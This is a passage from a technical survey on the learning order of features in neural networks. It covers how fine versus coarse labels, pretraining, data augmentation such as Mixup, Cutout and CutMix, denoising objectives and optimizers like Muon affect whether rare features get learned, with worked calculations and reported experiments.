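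The two stages justify two common remedies for wrong labels: stopping training at the end of the first stage, and keeping only the examples with a small loss, since these are the correctly labeled ones. Neither remedy suits data with rare features. At the end of Zou's first phase, the examples with a rare feature also have a large loss because, as with mislabeled examples, nothing the network has learned supports their labels. Stopping there leaves the rare feature unlearned, and discarding the examples with a large loss removes the only ones that contain it.

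## Do finer labels make the network learn fine-grained features?

If the labels name the breed, the network cannot fit a photograph of a Persian using ears alone, because other breeds have them too. The residual on that photograph stays large after the network has learned ears, so the network goes on to learn fur. Hong and colleagues prove this for the signal-noise model. In their experiments on real photographs, finer labels often improve accuracy, but the experiments do not measure which features the networks learned, or when.

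### What breed labels change in the gradient

Suppose there are 20 cat breeds and 20 dog breeds, with 100 photographs of each. With breed labels, the network has 40 scores, each with its own neurons, and it starts by giving every breed a probability of about 1/40, or 0.025. How fast a neuron learns a feature depends on the sum of the residuals over all the photographs that contain it:

| Labels | Neuron | Summed residuals for ears | Summed residuals for fur |
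|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Cat | 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Breed | Persian | 100 × 0.975 − 1,900 × 0.025 = 50 | 100 × 0.975 = 97.5 |

Breed labels only double the growth of the fur feature, but they make the ear feature grow 20 times more slowly, because each photograph of another cat breed subtracts a little of the ear feature from the Persian neuron's weights. Hong and colleagues describe the two speeds as similar in their main text. Their appendix puts the common feature's speed at between a quarter and two thirds of the fine-grained feature's, and the count above gives about half.

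The residuals also shrink differently. Let $u$ be a breed's response to ears and $v$ its response to its own fur, in the noise-free version that we solved for coarse labels. With $k$ breeds on each side,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac1k\,p_{\text{dogs}},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac1k\,\big(1-p_{\text{own breed}}\big),$$

where both probabilities are the network's answers on a cat photograph. Ears stop growing once the network can tell cats from dogs, but fur keeps growing until the network can tell the breeds apart. For $k=20$, the learning times are:

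| Labels and network | Ears reach 1 at time | Fur reaches 1 at time |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels | 2.8 | 1.3 billion |
| Breed labels, separate ear detectors for each breed | 62 | 21 |
| Breed labels, one ear detector for all cat breeds | 2.7 | 22 |

The second row follows the network of Hong and colleagues, which learns fur before ears. They gave each class its own neurons to simplify the proof, but acknowledge that real networks share features between classes. The third row is closer to practice because its classes share an ear detector. That detector adds to all 20 cat scores, so it learns from every cat photograph, as it does with coarse labels. The network again learns ears first, but fur follows soon after. Breed labels remove the enormous delay in both cases, but the order of learning depends on how the network shares its neurons.

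### The fine-label theorem

Hong and colleagues keep the data and network from their coarse-label theorem and still train only on easy samples, but they replace the coarse labels with finer ones, with at most $d^{0.4}$ subclasses per superclass. Within a polynomial number of steps, the network reaches an error that approaches zero as $d$ grows, on both easy and hard samples.

The network trained on breeds answers "cat" if its highest cat-breed score is above its highest dog-breed score, and "dog" if it is below. For the close-up of Persian fur with faint dog ears from the first section, the Persian score at time 21 (second row of the table) is 1.0 and the best dog score is about 0.07, so the network answers "cat". The coarse-label network scored the same image 0.1 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

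The fine-label theorem describes the network at one moment, when its response to each feature has reached a constant size. The coarse-label theorem holds throughout a polynomial training time. The limit on the number of subclasses is about 40 for $d=10{,}000$. Hong and colleagues regard much finer labels as pathological, with one label per image as the extreme case.

The theorem also assumes fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorize noise. This assumption probably matters more in practice, because memorization is the main risk when labels divide a fixed dataset into small classes. In the example with 100 photographs per breed, noise outgrows fur once the noise's squared length exceeds 100, whichever labels we use. Noise outgrows ears once its squared length exceeds 2,000 with coarse labels, but only about 51 with breed labels and separate detectors. Breed labels therefore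 give fur no advantage over noise, and they can remove most of the common feature's lead.

### Pretraining on ImageNet21k

Practitioners often pretrain a network on a large dataset with detailed labels, then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on the task of interest. Hong and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, on the 12.7 million training images of ImageNet21k. Its 21,843 labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. To make coarser labels, Hong and colleagues moved each label up this hierarchy by one to nine steps.

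They then tested each pretrained network on two tasks. In one, they fine-tuned it to sort the photographs of a different dataset, ImageNet1k, into 1,000 classes. They also tried linear probing on this task, which freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. In the other, they fine-tuned the network on ImageNet21k itself to decide whether an image shows a living thing. The table gives the best accuracy for each, in percent:

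| Pretraining classes | ImageNet1k, fine-tuned | ImageNet1k, linear probing | Living thing or not, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 93.4 |
| 5,995 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| 2,281 | 80.3 | 75.7 | 93.3 |
| 519 | 77.5 | 69.0 | 93.0 |
| 160 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 92.7 |
| 38 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 92.5 |
| 2 (baseline) | – | – | 92.1 |

The ImageNet1k columns show the largest differences, but they are a poor test of the theorem, which concerns a target task with coarser labels than pretraining. The three coarsest label sets have fewer classes than ImageNet1k, so the network must learn distinctions in fine-tuning that pretraining never required. Among the three finest sets, fine-tuned accuracy differs by only 2.2 points. In the 2023 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues also note that pretraining with about 1,000 classes was only slightly better than training on ImageNet1k alone, despite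 using about ten times as many images.

The living-thing task is closer to the theorem because the images stay the same and only the pretraining labels change. Pretraining on the finest labels removed about a sixth of the baseline's errors. But each result comes from a single run, so small differences, such as the one between the results for 5,995 and 2,281 classes, mean little.

With linear probing on this task, the network pretrained on the finest labels reached only 87.5%, against 91.7% for the one pretrained on the two-way task. This fits the theory badly, because in the signal-noise model a network that detects every breed's features should need little more than a new final layer to recognize the superclass. Fine labels gave an advantage only after fine-tuning had changed the whole network.

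### Biological, clustered and random labels

Hong and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, each with a biological classification. They used 500,000 training images and 11 superclasses. They pretrained ResNet-34 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on one set of labels, then fine-tuned it for 90 epochs on the 11 superclasses. The baseline used the 11 superclasses in both stages. Each result is the average of at least six runs.

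To see which kinds of detail help, they also made artificial labels by clustering the images according to their representations in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. One version clustered the images within each superclass separately, and another clustered the whole dataset at once.

| Pretraining labels | Number of classes | Lowest error (%) | Highest error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superclasses (baseline) | 11 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
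| Biological groups | 13 to 6,485 | 4.79 | 5.40 |
| Clusters within each superclass | 22 to 22,528 | 5.14 | 5.37 |
| Clusters across the whole dataset | 22 to 5,632 | 5.42 | 5.60 |
| Random labels | 22 to 500,000 | 6.10 | 6.61 |

Only the biological labels clearly helped. Clusters across the whole dataset can mix images from several superclasses, so training on them may teach the network features that are useless for telling the 11 superclasses apart. Random labels are worse because the images in a random class share no feature that distinguishes them from other classes. A network can fit such labels only by using details of individual images. The damage persisted through 90 epochs of fine-tuning with correct labels.

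Hong and colleagues describe the error curve for biological labels as U-shaped. For ResNet-34, the error falls from 5.40% with 13 classes to 4.79% with 1,103, then rises to 4.84% with 6,485. That rise is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the right side of the U. The rise is clearer for the deeper ResNet-50, from 4.20% to 4.33% over the same range. With 6,485 classes there are only about 77 images per class, so the error may rise because the network memorizes noise.

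Finer labels did not lower ResNet-50's error when Hong and colleagues split each ImageNet1k class, which has roughly 1,000 images, into two, four or eight clusters. The error was 23.3% without the split and between 23.4% and 23.8% with it.

More training also reduced the error. On iNaturalist, a single 90-epoch run on the 11 superclasses had an error of 5.87%, and a second round with the same labels reduced it to 5.25%. This gain was larger than the improvement the best biological labels made over the two-round baseline. Hong and colleagues gave the baseline this second round, so their comparison isolates the effect of the labels.

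### When coarse labels still teach subclass features

A network with coarse labels can learn subclass features if the data has no common feature. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which each example is one of $k$ perpendicular cluster centers plus Gaussian noise. The clusters are equally frequent, and the binary label depends only on the cluster. In our terms, each cat breed has its own feature, and there is no feature, such as ears, that all cats share.

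They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on the binary labels learns all the cluster features of a class equally, but merges them. Every cat neuron points in nearly the same direction, the average of the cat breeds' features. The network classifies ordinary examples almost perfectly, but small changes to the input can fool it. With five cat breeds and five dog breeds, subtracting slightly more than a tenth of every cat feature from a cat example and adding the same amount of every dog feature makes the network classify it as a dog. Because these ten changes are perpendicular, their combined length is only about 0.32 times that of one feature. With $k$ breeds in total, the length needed is about $1/\sqrt k$ of a feature, whereas a network that kept the features separate could withstand changes of about the length of a feature.

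Li, Pan and colleagues prove that when each example is labeled with its cluster, each neuron learns a single cluster feature, and the resulting classifier reaches that better level of robustness. They also construct a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but mixes their features, so the separation depends on which solution gradient descent finds as well as on the labels.

In experiments with ResNet-18 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten classes were more robust to deliberate changes to the images than networks trained on two merged classes. The theorem's setting has no common feature and no difference in frequency, so it doesn't establish a learning order. It shows that alignment with a fine-grained feature isn't enough to tell subclasses apart, because every neuron may be equally aligned with the features of all the subclasses.

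Real networks don't always merge subclasses completely. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) combined the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels. The last-layer representations of the two classes in each pair became nearly identical, but small differences still separated them. Yang and colleagues clustered the representations, trained a linear classifier on the clusters, and recovered the ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as good as training on all ten labels. The differences were still present after 1,000 epochs of training.

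This result doesn't contradict the coarse-label theorem, because airplanes and dogs have no obvious common feature, so a network has to recognize both. The theorem applies better to natural superclasses, and when Yang and colleagues used the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, not all subclasses separated.

Coarse labels can also change the overall organization of a network's representation. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on 1,000 classes with a similar network trained on four broad classes. The four-class network's representation was not just a less detailed version of the 1,000-class one.

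### Other explanations for the benefit

Finer labels could improve accuracy without changing the learning order. Hong and colleagues mention that finer labels might produce fewer saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall, but they don't test this.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, propose that fine labels act as a form of regularization, meaning that they steer training toward some solutions among the many that fit the data. They split the cross-entropy loss for a fine label into two parts. For a Persian cat,

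$$-\log p_{\text{Persian}}=-\log p_{\text{cat}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{Persian}}}{p_{\text{cat}}},$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the total probability of all cat breeds. The first part is the coarse loss, and the second penalizes confusion between breeds. This split agrees with the growth equations above, where the second part keeps fur growing after the network has separated cats from dogs. But the extra term could also help by ruling out solutions that overfit, even if no feature is rare.

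The experiments of Pirovano and colleagues fit this second explanation better. They trained small networks on image datasets and found that fine labels helped mostly when there were few images relative to the number of weights. The benefit also depended on how the classes were grouped. Fine labels never helped when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but they consistently helped when it was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars.

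The coarse-label theorem suggests that rare features go unlearned mainly in the natural grouping, where animals share common features. However, it predicts that finer labels help only on images that lack those common features, and an ordinary test set may contain too few such images to affect the average. The mixed grouping has hardly any common features to learn, so the gain there probably has another cause.

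None of these experiments tests the learning order directly. Hong and colleagues report average accuracy after training. The theory predicts their results, but other mechanisms could also produce them. In their 2023 version, they suggest that coarse pretraining already handles most images and that finer labels help with a small set of harder ones, but average accuracy doesn't show which images improved. A better test would identify the images that lack the common feature, then measure whether finer labels mainly help the network classify those images and when during training this happens.

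Yang and colleagues followed the representations during training and found that clusters for the original ten classes appeared before the network had finished merging them into five. This is evidence that subclass structure can appear early, but only for pairs of classes that have little in common.

### Do the features survive fine-tuning?

Learning rare features in pretraining would bring little benefit if fine-tuning erased them. Hong and colleagues argue informally that fine-tuning cannot erase them in their model. Fur detectors respond only to fur, and every photograph of a Persian adds more of the fur feature to their weights, so fine-tuning on coarse labels can strengthen the detectors but not weaken them. The argument assumes that features are perpendicular.

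Later work finds that features can disappear when that protection is missing. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves in a simplified model that pretrained features persist if they are absent from the fine-tuning data, since they receive no gradient, while fine-tuning overwrites features that overlap with the new data. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds in a two-layer diagonal network, where each input coordinate is its own feature, that large fine-tuning steps cause the network to lose pretrained features that the new task does not need. Persian fur does not exactly match either case, because it is present in the fine-tuning photographs and predicts the label, but ears make it redundant.

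The size of the starting weights matters as well. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show that pretraining a diagonal linear network can make a feature easier to reuse in fine-tuning, but this advantage disappears if the initial weights are too large. They also trained ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random pairs. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new task, as their theory predicts.

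Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show how a network can keep old features while it learns a new one. Their network starts with all but one of the features it needs, plus one very small neuron. They train the output layer much faster than the hidden layer, so a neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to $1/\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is its weight vector. A neuron whose weight vector is 100 times shorter than the others turns 10,000 times faster, so it learns the missing feature while the others barely move. With ordinary fine-tuning, where both layers learn at the same speed, the pretrained features can change substantially.

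In the ImageNet21k experiment, fine-tuning for too long reduced the benefit of fine labels. Hong and colleagues took the network pretrained on the finest labels and fine-tuned it for 90 epochs on the living-thing task. Its validation accuracy peaked while they were still raising the step size at the start, then declined as the training loss kept falling. Ten epochs with a smaller step size gave 93.4%, compared with 92.8% after 90 epochs at the largest step size. The longer run still beat the baseline's 92.1%.

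## Can data augmentation or a different training task even out the order?

Data augmentation and a different training task can each partly even out the order. Augmentation can make a two-layer network learn rare features that it misses under ordinary training. Theorems prove this for mirror images and similar transformations, and for Mixup, Cutout and CutMix. Training a network to remove noise from images, instead of classifying them, also narrows the gap between quickly and slowly learned patterns. Only CutMix provably makes the network learn all features equally strongly, but it also makes the network memorize noise just as strongly.

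In the growth law, a feature's speed depends on its frequency, its strength, the residual and the slope of the activation. Each method changes one of these factors:

| Method | What it does | Factor it changes for the rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror images and similar | Turns a common feature into a rare one | Frequency |
| Mixup | Averages two images and their labels | Slope |
| Cutout | Deletes random patches | Residual |
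| CutMix | Pastes patches of one image into another and mixes the labels | Residual |
| Denoising | Asks the network to predict noise added to an image | Slope |

### Raising the frequency

Suppose 980 of 1,000 cow photographs show a cow facing right and 20 show one facing left. With a cubic activation and noise of length 5, the cutoff frequency from the previous sections is 0.125, so the network would memorize the left-facing cows, which have a frequency of 0.02. If we add the mirror image of every photograph, each view appears in 1,000 of 2,000 images. The left-facing view then has a frequency of 0.5, and the cutoff falls to about 0.06.

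Shen and colleagues prove the general version. Their data has $K$ features, and they add $K-1$ transformed copies of the training set, chosen so that every feature ends up with frequency $1/K$. When the network first fits this larger set by a fixed margin, it has learned all $K$ features, and its error on new examples is close to zero.

Repeating the rare photographs would not work as well. If we include each left-facing cow 49 times, that view becomes as common as the other one, but each noise patch also appears 49 times, so the noise keeps the same advantage over the feature. The transformations in the theorem avoid this because they also scramble the noise patch, so the copy's noise hardly overlaps with the original's.

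This approach requires a known transformation that turns one feature into the other. Where none exists, generated images could be used instead. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) uses a two-layer network with a cubic activation to analyze targeted augmentation with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. By the growth law, such images should help if they reproduce the rare feature with new noise.

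Augmentation can also lower the frequency of a misleading feature. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to some CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, and tested it on photographs without the row. Moving only the row, by at most two pixels up or down in each epoch, improved test accuracy, although its position still distinguished cats from dogs. The shifts spread the row over five positions, so each appeared about a fifth as often and was harder to learn.

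In another experiment, Shen and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 50,000 images but replaced some photographs with altered copies of others, making at most one copy of each. As long as at least half of the images were original photographs, a copy raised accuracy nearly as much as a new photograph. One fixed copy per image is unlikely to teach the network to ignore shifts in general, so they read this as evidence that copies make useful features more frequent. The result also fits the simpler view that augmentation provides more data.

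### Mixup: the common feature pulls up the rare one

Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images, $\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2$, and averages their labels with the same weights. Sometimes a common feature $v$ from one image falls in the same patch as a rare feature $v'$ from the other, giving the patch $\lambda v+(1-\lambda)v'$. A neuron that has learned $v$ responds strongly to this patch, so the gradient step adds the whole patch to its weights, including the $v'$ part.

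Zou and colleagues analyze this with a quadratic activation, whose slope grows with the neuron's response. Let $a$ be a neuron's alignment with the common feature and $b$ its alignment with the rare feature of the same class. Without constants, the early growth is

$$\frac{da}{dt}=a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\rho\,b+\frac{\rho}{P}\,a .$$

The last term is new. Its coefficient, $\rho/P$, contains $\rho$ because one of the two images must hold the rare feature, and $1/P$ because both features must land in the same one of the $P$ patches. As $a$ grows exponentially, this term raises $b$ to about $\rho/P$ times $a$. In the earlier example with 10,000 training images, $\rho$ was 0.001 and both alignments started at $10^{-12}$. With ten patches, $b$ reaches about 0.0001 when $a$ reaches 1, whereas under ordinary training $b$ stays near $10^{-12}$.

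Mixup also combines cats with dogs, but the updates from those pairs cancel. Suppose $\lambda=0.7$ and a patch mixes a common cat feature with a rare dog feature. The cat neuron's residual is $0.7-0.5=0.2$ if the image is 70% cat and $0.3-0.5=-0.2$ if it is 30% cat, so one image moves the neuron toward the rare dog feature and the other moves it away by the same amount. Pairs of cats all have a residual near 0.5, so their updates add up.

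The rare feature remains far weaker than the common one, but in the model of Zou and colleagues it only has to outweigh the faint common features that could mislead the network. Those have a strength of about $1/n$, so the rare feature is strong enough if $\rho/P$ is larger than $1/n$. Since $\rho$ is about $n^{-3/4}$, with ten patches this condition requires more than about 10,000 training images, ignoring constants.

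Their theorem states that at some point within about $1/\eta$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, a network trained with Mixup has almost zero test error. The theorem guarantees this for only one step, so it doesn't cover the end of a long run.

This moment comes early, while the common feature is still growing, so Zou and colleagues suggest switching Mixup off partway through training. They show that the rare feature's alignment then stays at least as high, up to constants, because ordinary training on examples with the feature can only strengthen it.

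They tested this on artificial data with 300 examples, patches of 2,000 numbers, a rare feature in 10% of examples and noise of standard deviation 0.15. Each class has about 15 examples with the rare feature, while the squared length of a noise vector is about 45, so noise should outgrow the rare feature by a factor of three under ordinary training. The network learned the rare feature much less under ordinary training than under Mixup. When they switched Mixup off after 10,000 of 20,000 steps, the network's alignment with the rare feature did not fall, and its alignment with the common feature rose.

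On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and stopped Mixup after 50, 125 or 150. For a ResNet-18 without other augmentation, stopping after 125 epochs gave substantially higher test accuracy than using Mixup throughout. With random crops, flips and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), stopping after 150 epochs was better for all four networks they tried, especially the two simpler ones. This supports the claim that most of Mixup's benefit comes early in training, but it doesn't show that rare features caused the gain.

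Zou and colleagues also tested a common explanation for why Mixup helps, that it trains the network to behave linearly between examples. They mixed images in one proportion and labels in another, for example 0.7 and 0.8. The gains over ordinary training were similar to or larger than those from standard Mixup, so the proportions don't need to match.

### Cutout: deleting the noise

In the model of Oh and Yun, ordinary training fits examples with a rare feature by memorizing their strong noise. If an image has eight patches and Cutout deletes two at random, about 21% of the copies lose the strong noise but keep the feature. Memorizing the strong noise doesn't help fit these copies, so their residuals stay large. Only the weaker background noise is left to memorize, and under the model's assumptions the network learns the rare feature faster than it memorizes that noise.

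Oh and Yun prove that a network trained with Cutout learns common and rare features but still does no better than chance on examples with extremely rare features. The network learns background noise faster than it learns those features, and the noise fills too many patches for Cutout to remove all of it.

In the simulation described earlier, the network also learned the common and rare features under Cutout, but not the extremely rare one. Background noise grew six times as fast as the extremely rare feature but only twice as fast as the rare one, which is probably too small a lead for the noise to fit the copies before the rare feature grows.

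Cutout can also increase memorization. When it deletes two of eight patches, a quarter of the copies lose the feature. According to the theorem, the network still fits these copies, which it can do only by memorizing their noise. A larger cut removes more noise but also more features, because Cutout deletes patches without regard to their content.

### CutMix: making every patch count equally

CutMix replaces some patches of one image with the patches at the same positions in another, and mixes the labels in proportion. An image with three patches from a cat and one from a dog gets the label "75% cat, 25% dog".

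Oh and Yun prove that at the global minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of every training image from the same class contributes the same amount to the network's output, whether the patch holds a common feature, an extremely rare feature or noise.

We can describe the network by the contribution of each patch instead of by its weights. The output for a mixed image is a sum of these contributions, and the loss is a convex function of that sum, so the loss is convex in the contributions. This means the loss at an average of several sets of contributions is never above the average of their losses. The loss also stays the same if we swap two images of the same class, or reorder the patch positions in all images at once. If we average any set of contributions over all these swaps and reorderings, the result is uniform within each class, and by convexity its loss is no higher than before. Uniform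 contributions can therefore reach the lowest loss.

A common feature's contribution is also finite. For images with three patches and two equally large classes, if CutMix chooses the number of pasted patches uniformly from zero to three, minimizing the loss gives a contribution of about 1.4 per patch. If a common feature contributed much more, the network would be too confident on an image that is only one-third cat. The residual would become negative, and training would push the contribution down again. In the simulation, the response to the common feature went up and down during training.

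Oh and Yun prove that gradient descent gets close to this minimum within a polynomial number of steps, and that the network then classifies almost every new example correctly, including those with extremely rare features. In the simulation, the network learned all three features almost evenly.

The drawback is that the network also memorizes noise. In a three-patch training image, the two noise patches contribute as much to the network's output as the feature does. On a new example, only the feature's contribution carries over, and overlaps between the new noise and the memorized noise add a random amount. The theorem's assumptions keep this amount negligible, but a rough calculation suggests that in the simulation it could be about as large as the feature's contribution. Oh and Yun acknowledge that memorizing noise may reduce performance in practice, and suggest choosing the pasted patches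 more carefully.

Both methods improved accuracy on real photographs. Oh and Yun trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with random crops and flips. Test accuracy was 95.16% without further augmentation, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix.

To find out which images augmentation helped the networks classify, they trained on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and tested on the rest. They compared the misclassified images by C-score, a published measure of how regular an image is, with lower scores for harder images. The average score of the errors was 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. This order matches the theory, since the remaining errors are increasingly unusual images. But the differences are small, and any method that fixes the easier errors first would show the same pattern. Some of the images that only the augmented networks classified correctly,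 such as frogs with odd colors, do look like they have rare features.

### Does the benefit come early or late?

According to Zou and colleagues, Mixup helps early in training, while Oh and Yun conclude from their theorem and simulation that CutMix helps late, especially with extremely rare features. Both can be right because the methods work differently. Mixup uses the rapid growth of the common feature, which ends once the network fits most examples. CutMix relies on mixed labels that keep correcting the network until the slowly learned features have caught up.

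If so, switching CutMix off early should leave extremely rare features unlearned, while switching Mixup off early should do little harm. The CIFAR-10 experiments with early stopping cover only Mixup. The proofs also use different activations, quadratic for Mixup and nearly linear for CutMix. Mixup's effect depends on the activation's slope rising with the neuron's response, so the effect would be much weaker with ReLU.

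### When both features are common

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one that wrote *Feature Averaging*, reach a different conclusion about Mixup in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. They use Allen-Zhu and Li's data model, in which each class has two equally common features and ordinary training learns only one.

Their account separates two effects of augmentation. The first is removing part of the useful content, as Cutout, random cropping and color changes do. If Cutout hides a car's headlights, a network that has learned only headlights has a large residual on that image and has to learn the wheels. Li and colleagues prove that the network then learns both features.

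The second effect is mixing in content from other images, as Mixup does. They prove that the network then responds more strongly to the features it learns, by a factor of at least $0.6/(0.6-C_2-C_3)$, where $C_2$ measures how much mixing weakens the image's own features and $C_3$ how much it strengthens foreign ones. If both are 0.2, the factor is at least three. This makes the network more resistant to noise, but the network still doesn't learn the second feature, and its accuracy on ordinary test images stays the same.

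Li and colleagues disagree with Zou and colleagues because they start from different assumptions. In Zou's model, the network can learn a rare feature from a patch that also holds a common one. Li and colleagues assume only that mixing changes the strengths of the features. Both of a class's features remain visible in most images, so learning one is still enough to identify the class.

They tested the methods on CIFAR-100 with two image classifiers. Test accuracy in percent was:

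| Augmentation | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 73.8 |
| Color changes | 64.2 | 74.3 |
| Cutout | 66.9 | 77.6 |
| Random cropping | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Mixup | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| CutMix | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Random cropping and Mixup | 71.4 | 79.6 |

Combining removal and mixing gave the best results, as their theory predicts, and the pattern was the same on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. However, Mixup alone raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points on ordinary test images, where their theorem predicts no change. Real test images may count as noisy in their sense, or Mixup may also teach new features, as Zou and colleagues argue, but accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

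### Removing noise instead of classifying

A network can also learn features without labels. A diffusion model learns to generate images by denoising, which means predicting the random noise that was mixed into a training image. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this task with classification on two-patch data like that of Cao and colleagues, with a feature $\mu$ and noise $\xi$. The noise $\xi$ is fixed for each training image, unlike the noise that the network has to predict.

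Both networks have a quadratic activation, but their outputs differ. The classifier adds up the squared responses to get a score. In the denoising network, each neuron multiplies its squared response by its own weight vector, so the output is a whole patch. Let the noisy patch be $c_1x+c_2\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original patch and $\varepsilon$ is the added noise. Training rewards a neuron when its output points along $\varepsilon$, and the average of this reward is

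$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w,c_1x+c_2\varepsilon\rangle^2\,\langle w,\varepsilon\rangle\big]=2c_1c_2\,\|w\|^2\,\langle w,x\rangle .$$

The right side is linear in the alignment $\langle w,x\rangle$, so the pull toward $x$ doesn't depend on how well the neuron already aligns with $x$. While the weights keep roughly their starting length, alignment grows at a constant rate, and a pattern that is slightly ahead gains no further advantage. The feature grows in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2$ and the noise of each training image grows in proportion to $\|\xi\|^2/n$, so their ratio is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

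Han and colleagues prove that this ratio holds until training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The classifier's alignments instead grow exponentially, so it learns almost only the feature or almost only the noise, depending on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, much as in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

In an experiment with 30 examples in 1,000 dimensions, noise quickly dominated what the classifier learned at $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.75$, and the feature quickly dominated at 6.75. The denoising network learned both the feature and the noise in each case, roughly in the predicted proportion, but it needed 40,000 training steps, compared with 500 for the classifier.

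Han and colleagues then used 100 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, each paired with a patch of pure noise. The classifier relied mainly on the noise patch when they dimmed the digits to a tenth of their brightness, and mainly on the digits at half brightness. The denoising network learned both patches in each case.

These results compare a feature with noise, so they don't directly test common features against rare ones. Han and colleagues only hypothesize that denoising would help with rare features. The formula above suggests a modest benefit. A feature found in a tenth of the images would grow a tenth as fast as one found in all of them, as in a ReLU classifier. When the common feature's alignment reaches 1, the rare feature's would be about 0.1, compared with 0.016 in the earlier quadratic classifier example.

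The theorem also covers only a narrow case, with separate weights for each level of added noise, a fixed number of neurons and a dimension that grows at least as fast as $n^7$. When the feature is weak, a network that learns in proportion learns mostly noise. At $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.1$, the denoising network's alignment with the noise of its training images would be about ten times its alignment with the feature.

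## Does the choice of optimizer or step size change the order?

The growth law describes plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Other optimizers transform the gradient first, which changes the order of learning only if it changes the relative sizes of different features' steps. Normalized gradient descent, for example, divides the whole gradient by its length. This speeds up training when gradients are small, but a feature ten times as common as another still grows by ten times as much per step.

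Muon, an optimizer now common in language model training, changes the relative growth rates of common and rare features and can make them equal. Adam does so only when the input represents the features suitably. Sharpness-aware minimization and large step sizes can favor features that small gradient steps would learn late or not at all.

### How Muon equalizes growth

Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole, using the singular value decomposition of its update matrix. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size, called its singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. In practice, it first averages recent gradients and then approximates this result with a few matrix multiplications. Most theorems study spectral gradient descent, a simpler method that uses the exact decomposition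 of the current gradient.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one responding to ears and one to fur, and each input number holds one feature. Ears are ten times as common, so gradient descent adds a small multiple of

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 0.5 and 0.05. Spectral gradient descent replaces both with 1, so each neuron gains the same amount of its feature.

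This also works when the features don't line up with single input numbers or neurons. Let $a=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and suppose the layer has to link $a$ to $a$ (common) and $b$ to $b$ (rare). Then

$$G=0.5\,aa^\top+0.05\,bb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.275&0.225\\0.225&0.275\end{pmatrix}.$$

No single entry of this matrix belongs to the rare link, but the decomposition finds the two pieces and gives each the size 1.

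The features grow equally only if they go to different outputs. If a single neuron responds to both ears and fur, its update is one row, $(0.5, 0.05)$. A matrix with one row has only one singular value, the norm of the row, so spectral gradient descent rescales the row to $(0.995, 0.0995)$ and ears still grow ten times as fast as fur.

The network in Hong and colleagues' coarse-label theorem has separate detector neurons for ears and fur, so spectral gradient descent would strengthen both features equally. It would continue to do so after the network classifies the photographs correctly, because setting the singular values to 1 removes the effect of the residual as well as that of the feature's frequency. This is a calculation for their model without noise, not a theorem. With a fixed training set, noise in individual examples also produces weak components of the gradient, and Muon would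 enlarge those too.

### Rare classes

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solve a case exactly. Each class has its own mean vector, all of length $\mu$ and perpendicular to each other, and its examples are that vector plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate. Class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the data. A linear model learns to output the class under squared loss, averaged over the whole distribution. Starting from zero, its weight for class $c$ is

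$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{\mu p_c}{\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2}\Big(1-e^{-(\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2)t}\Big),\qquad \text{spectral: } \min\Big(t,\;\frac{\mu p_c}{\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2}\Big).$$

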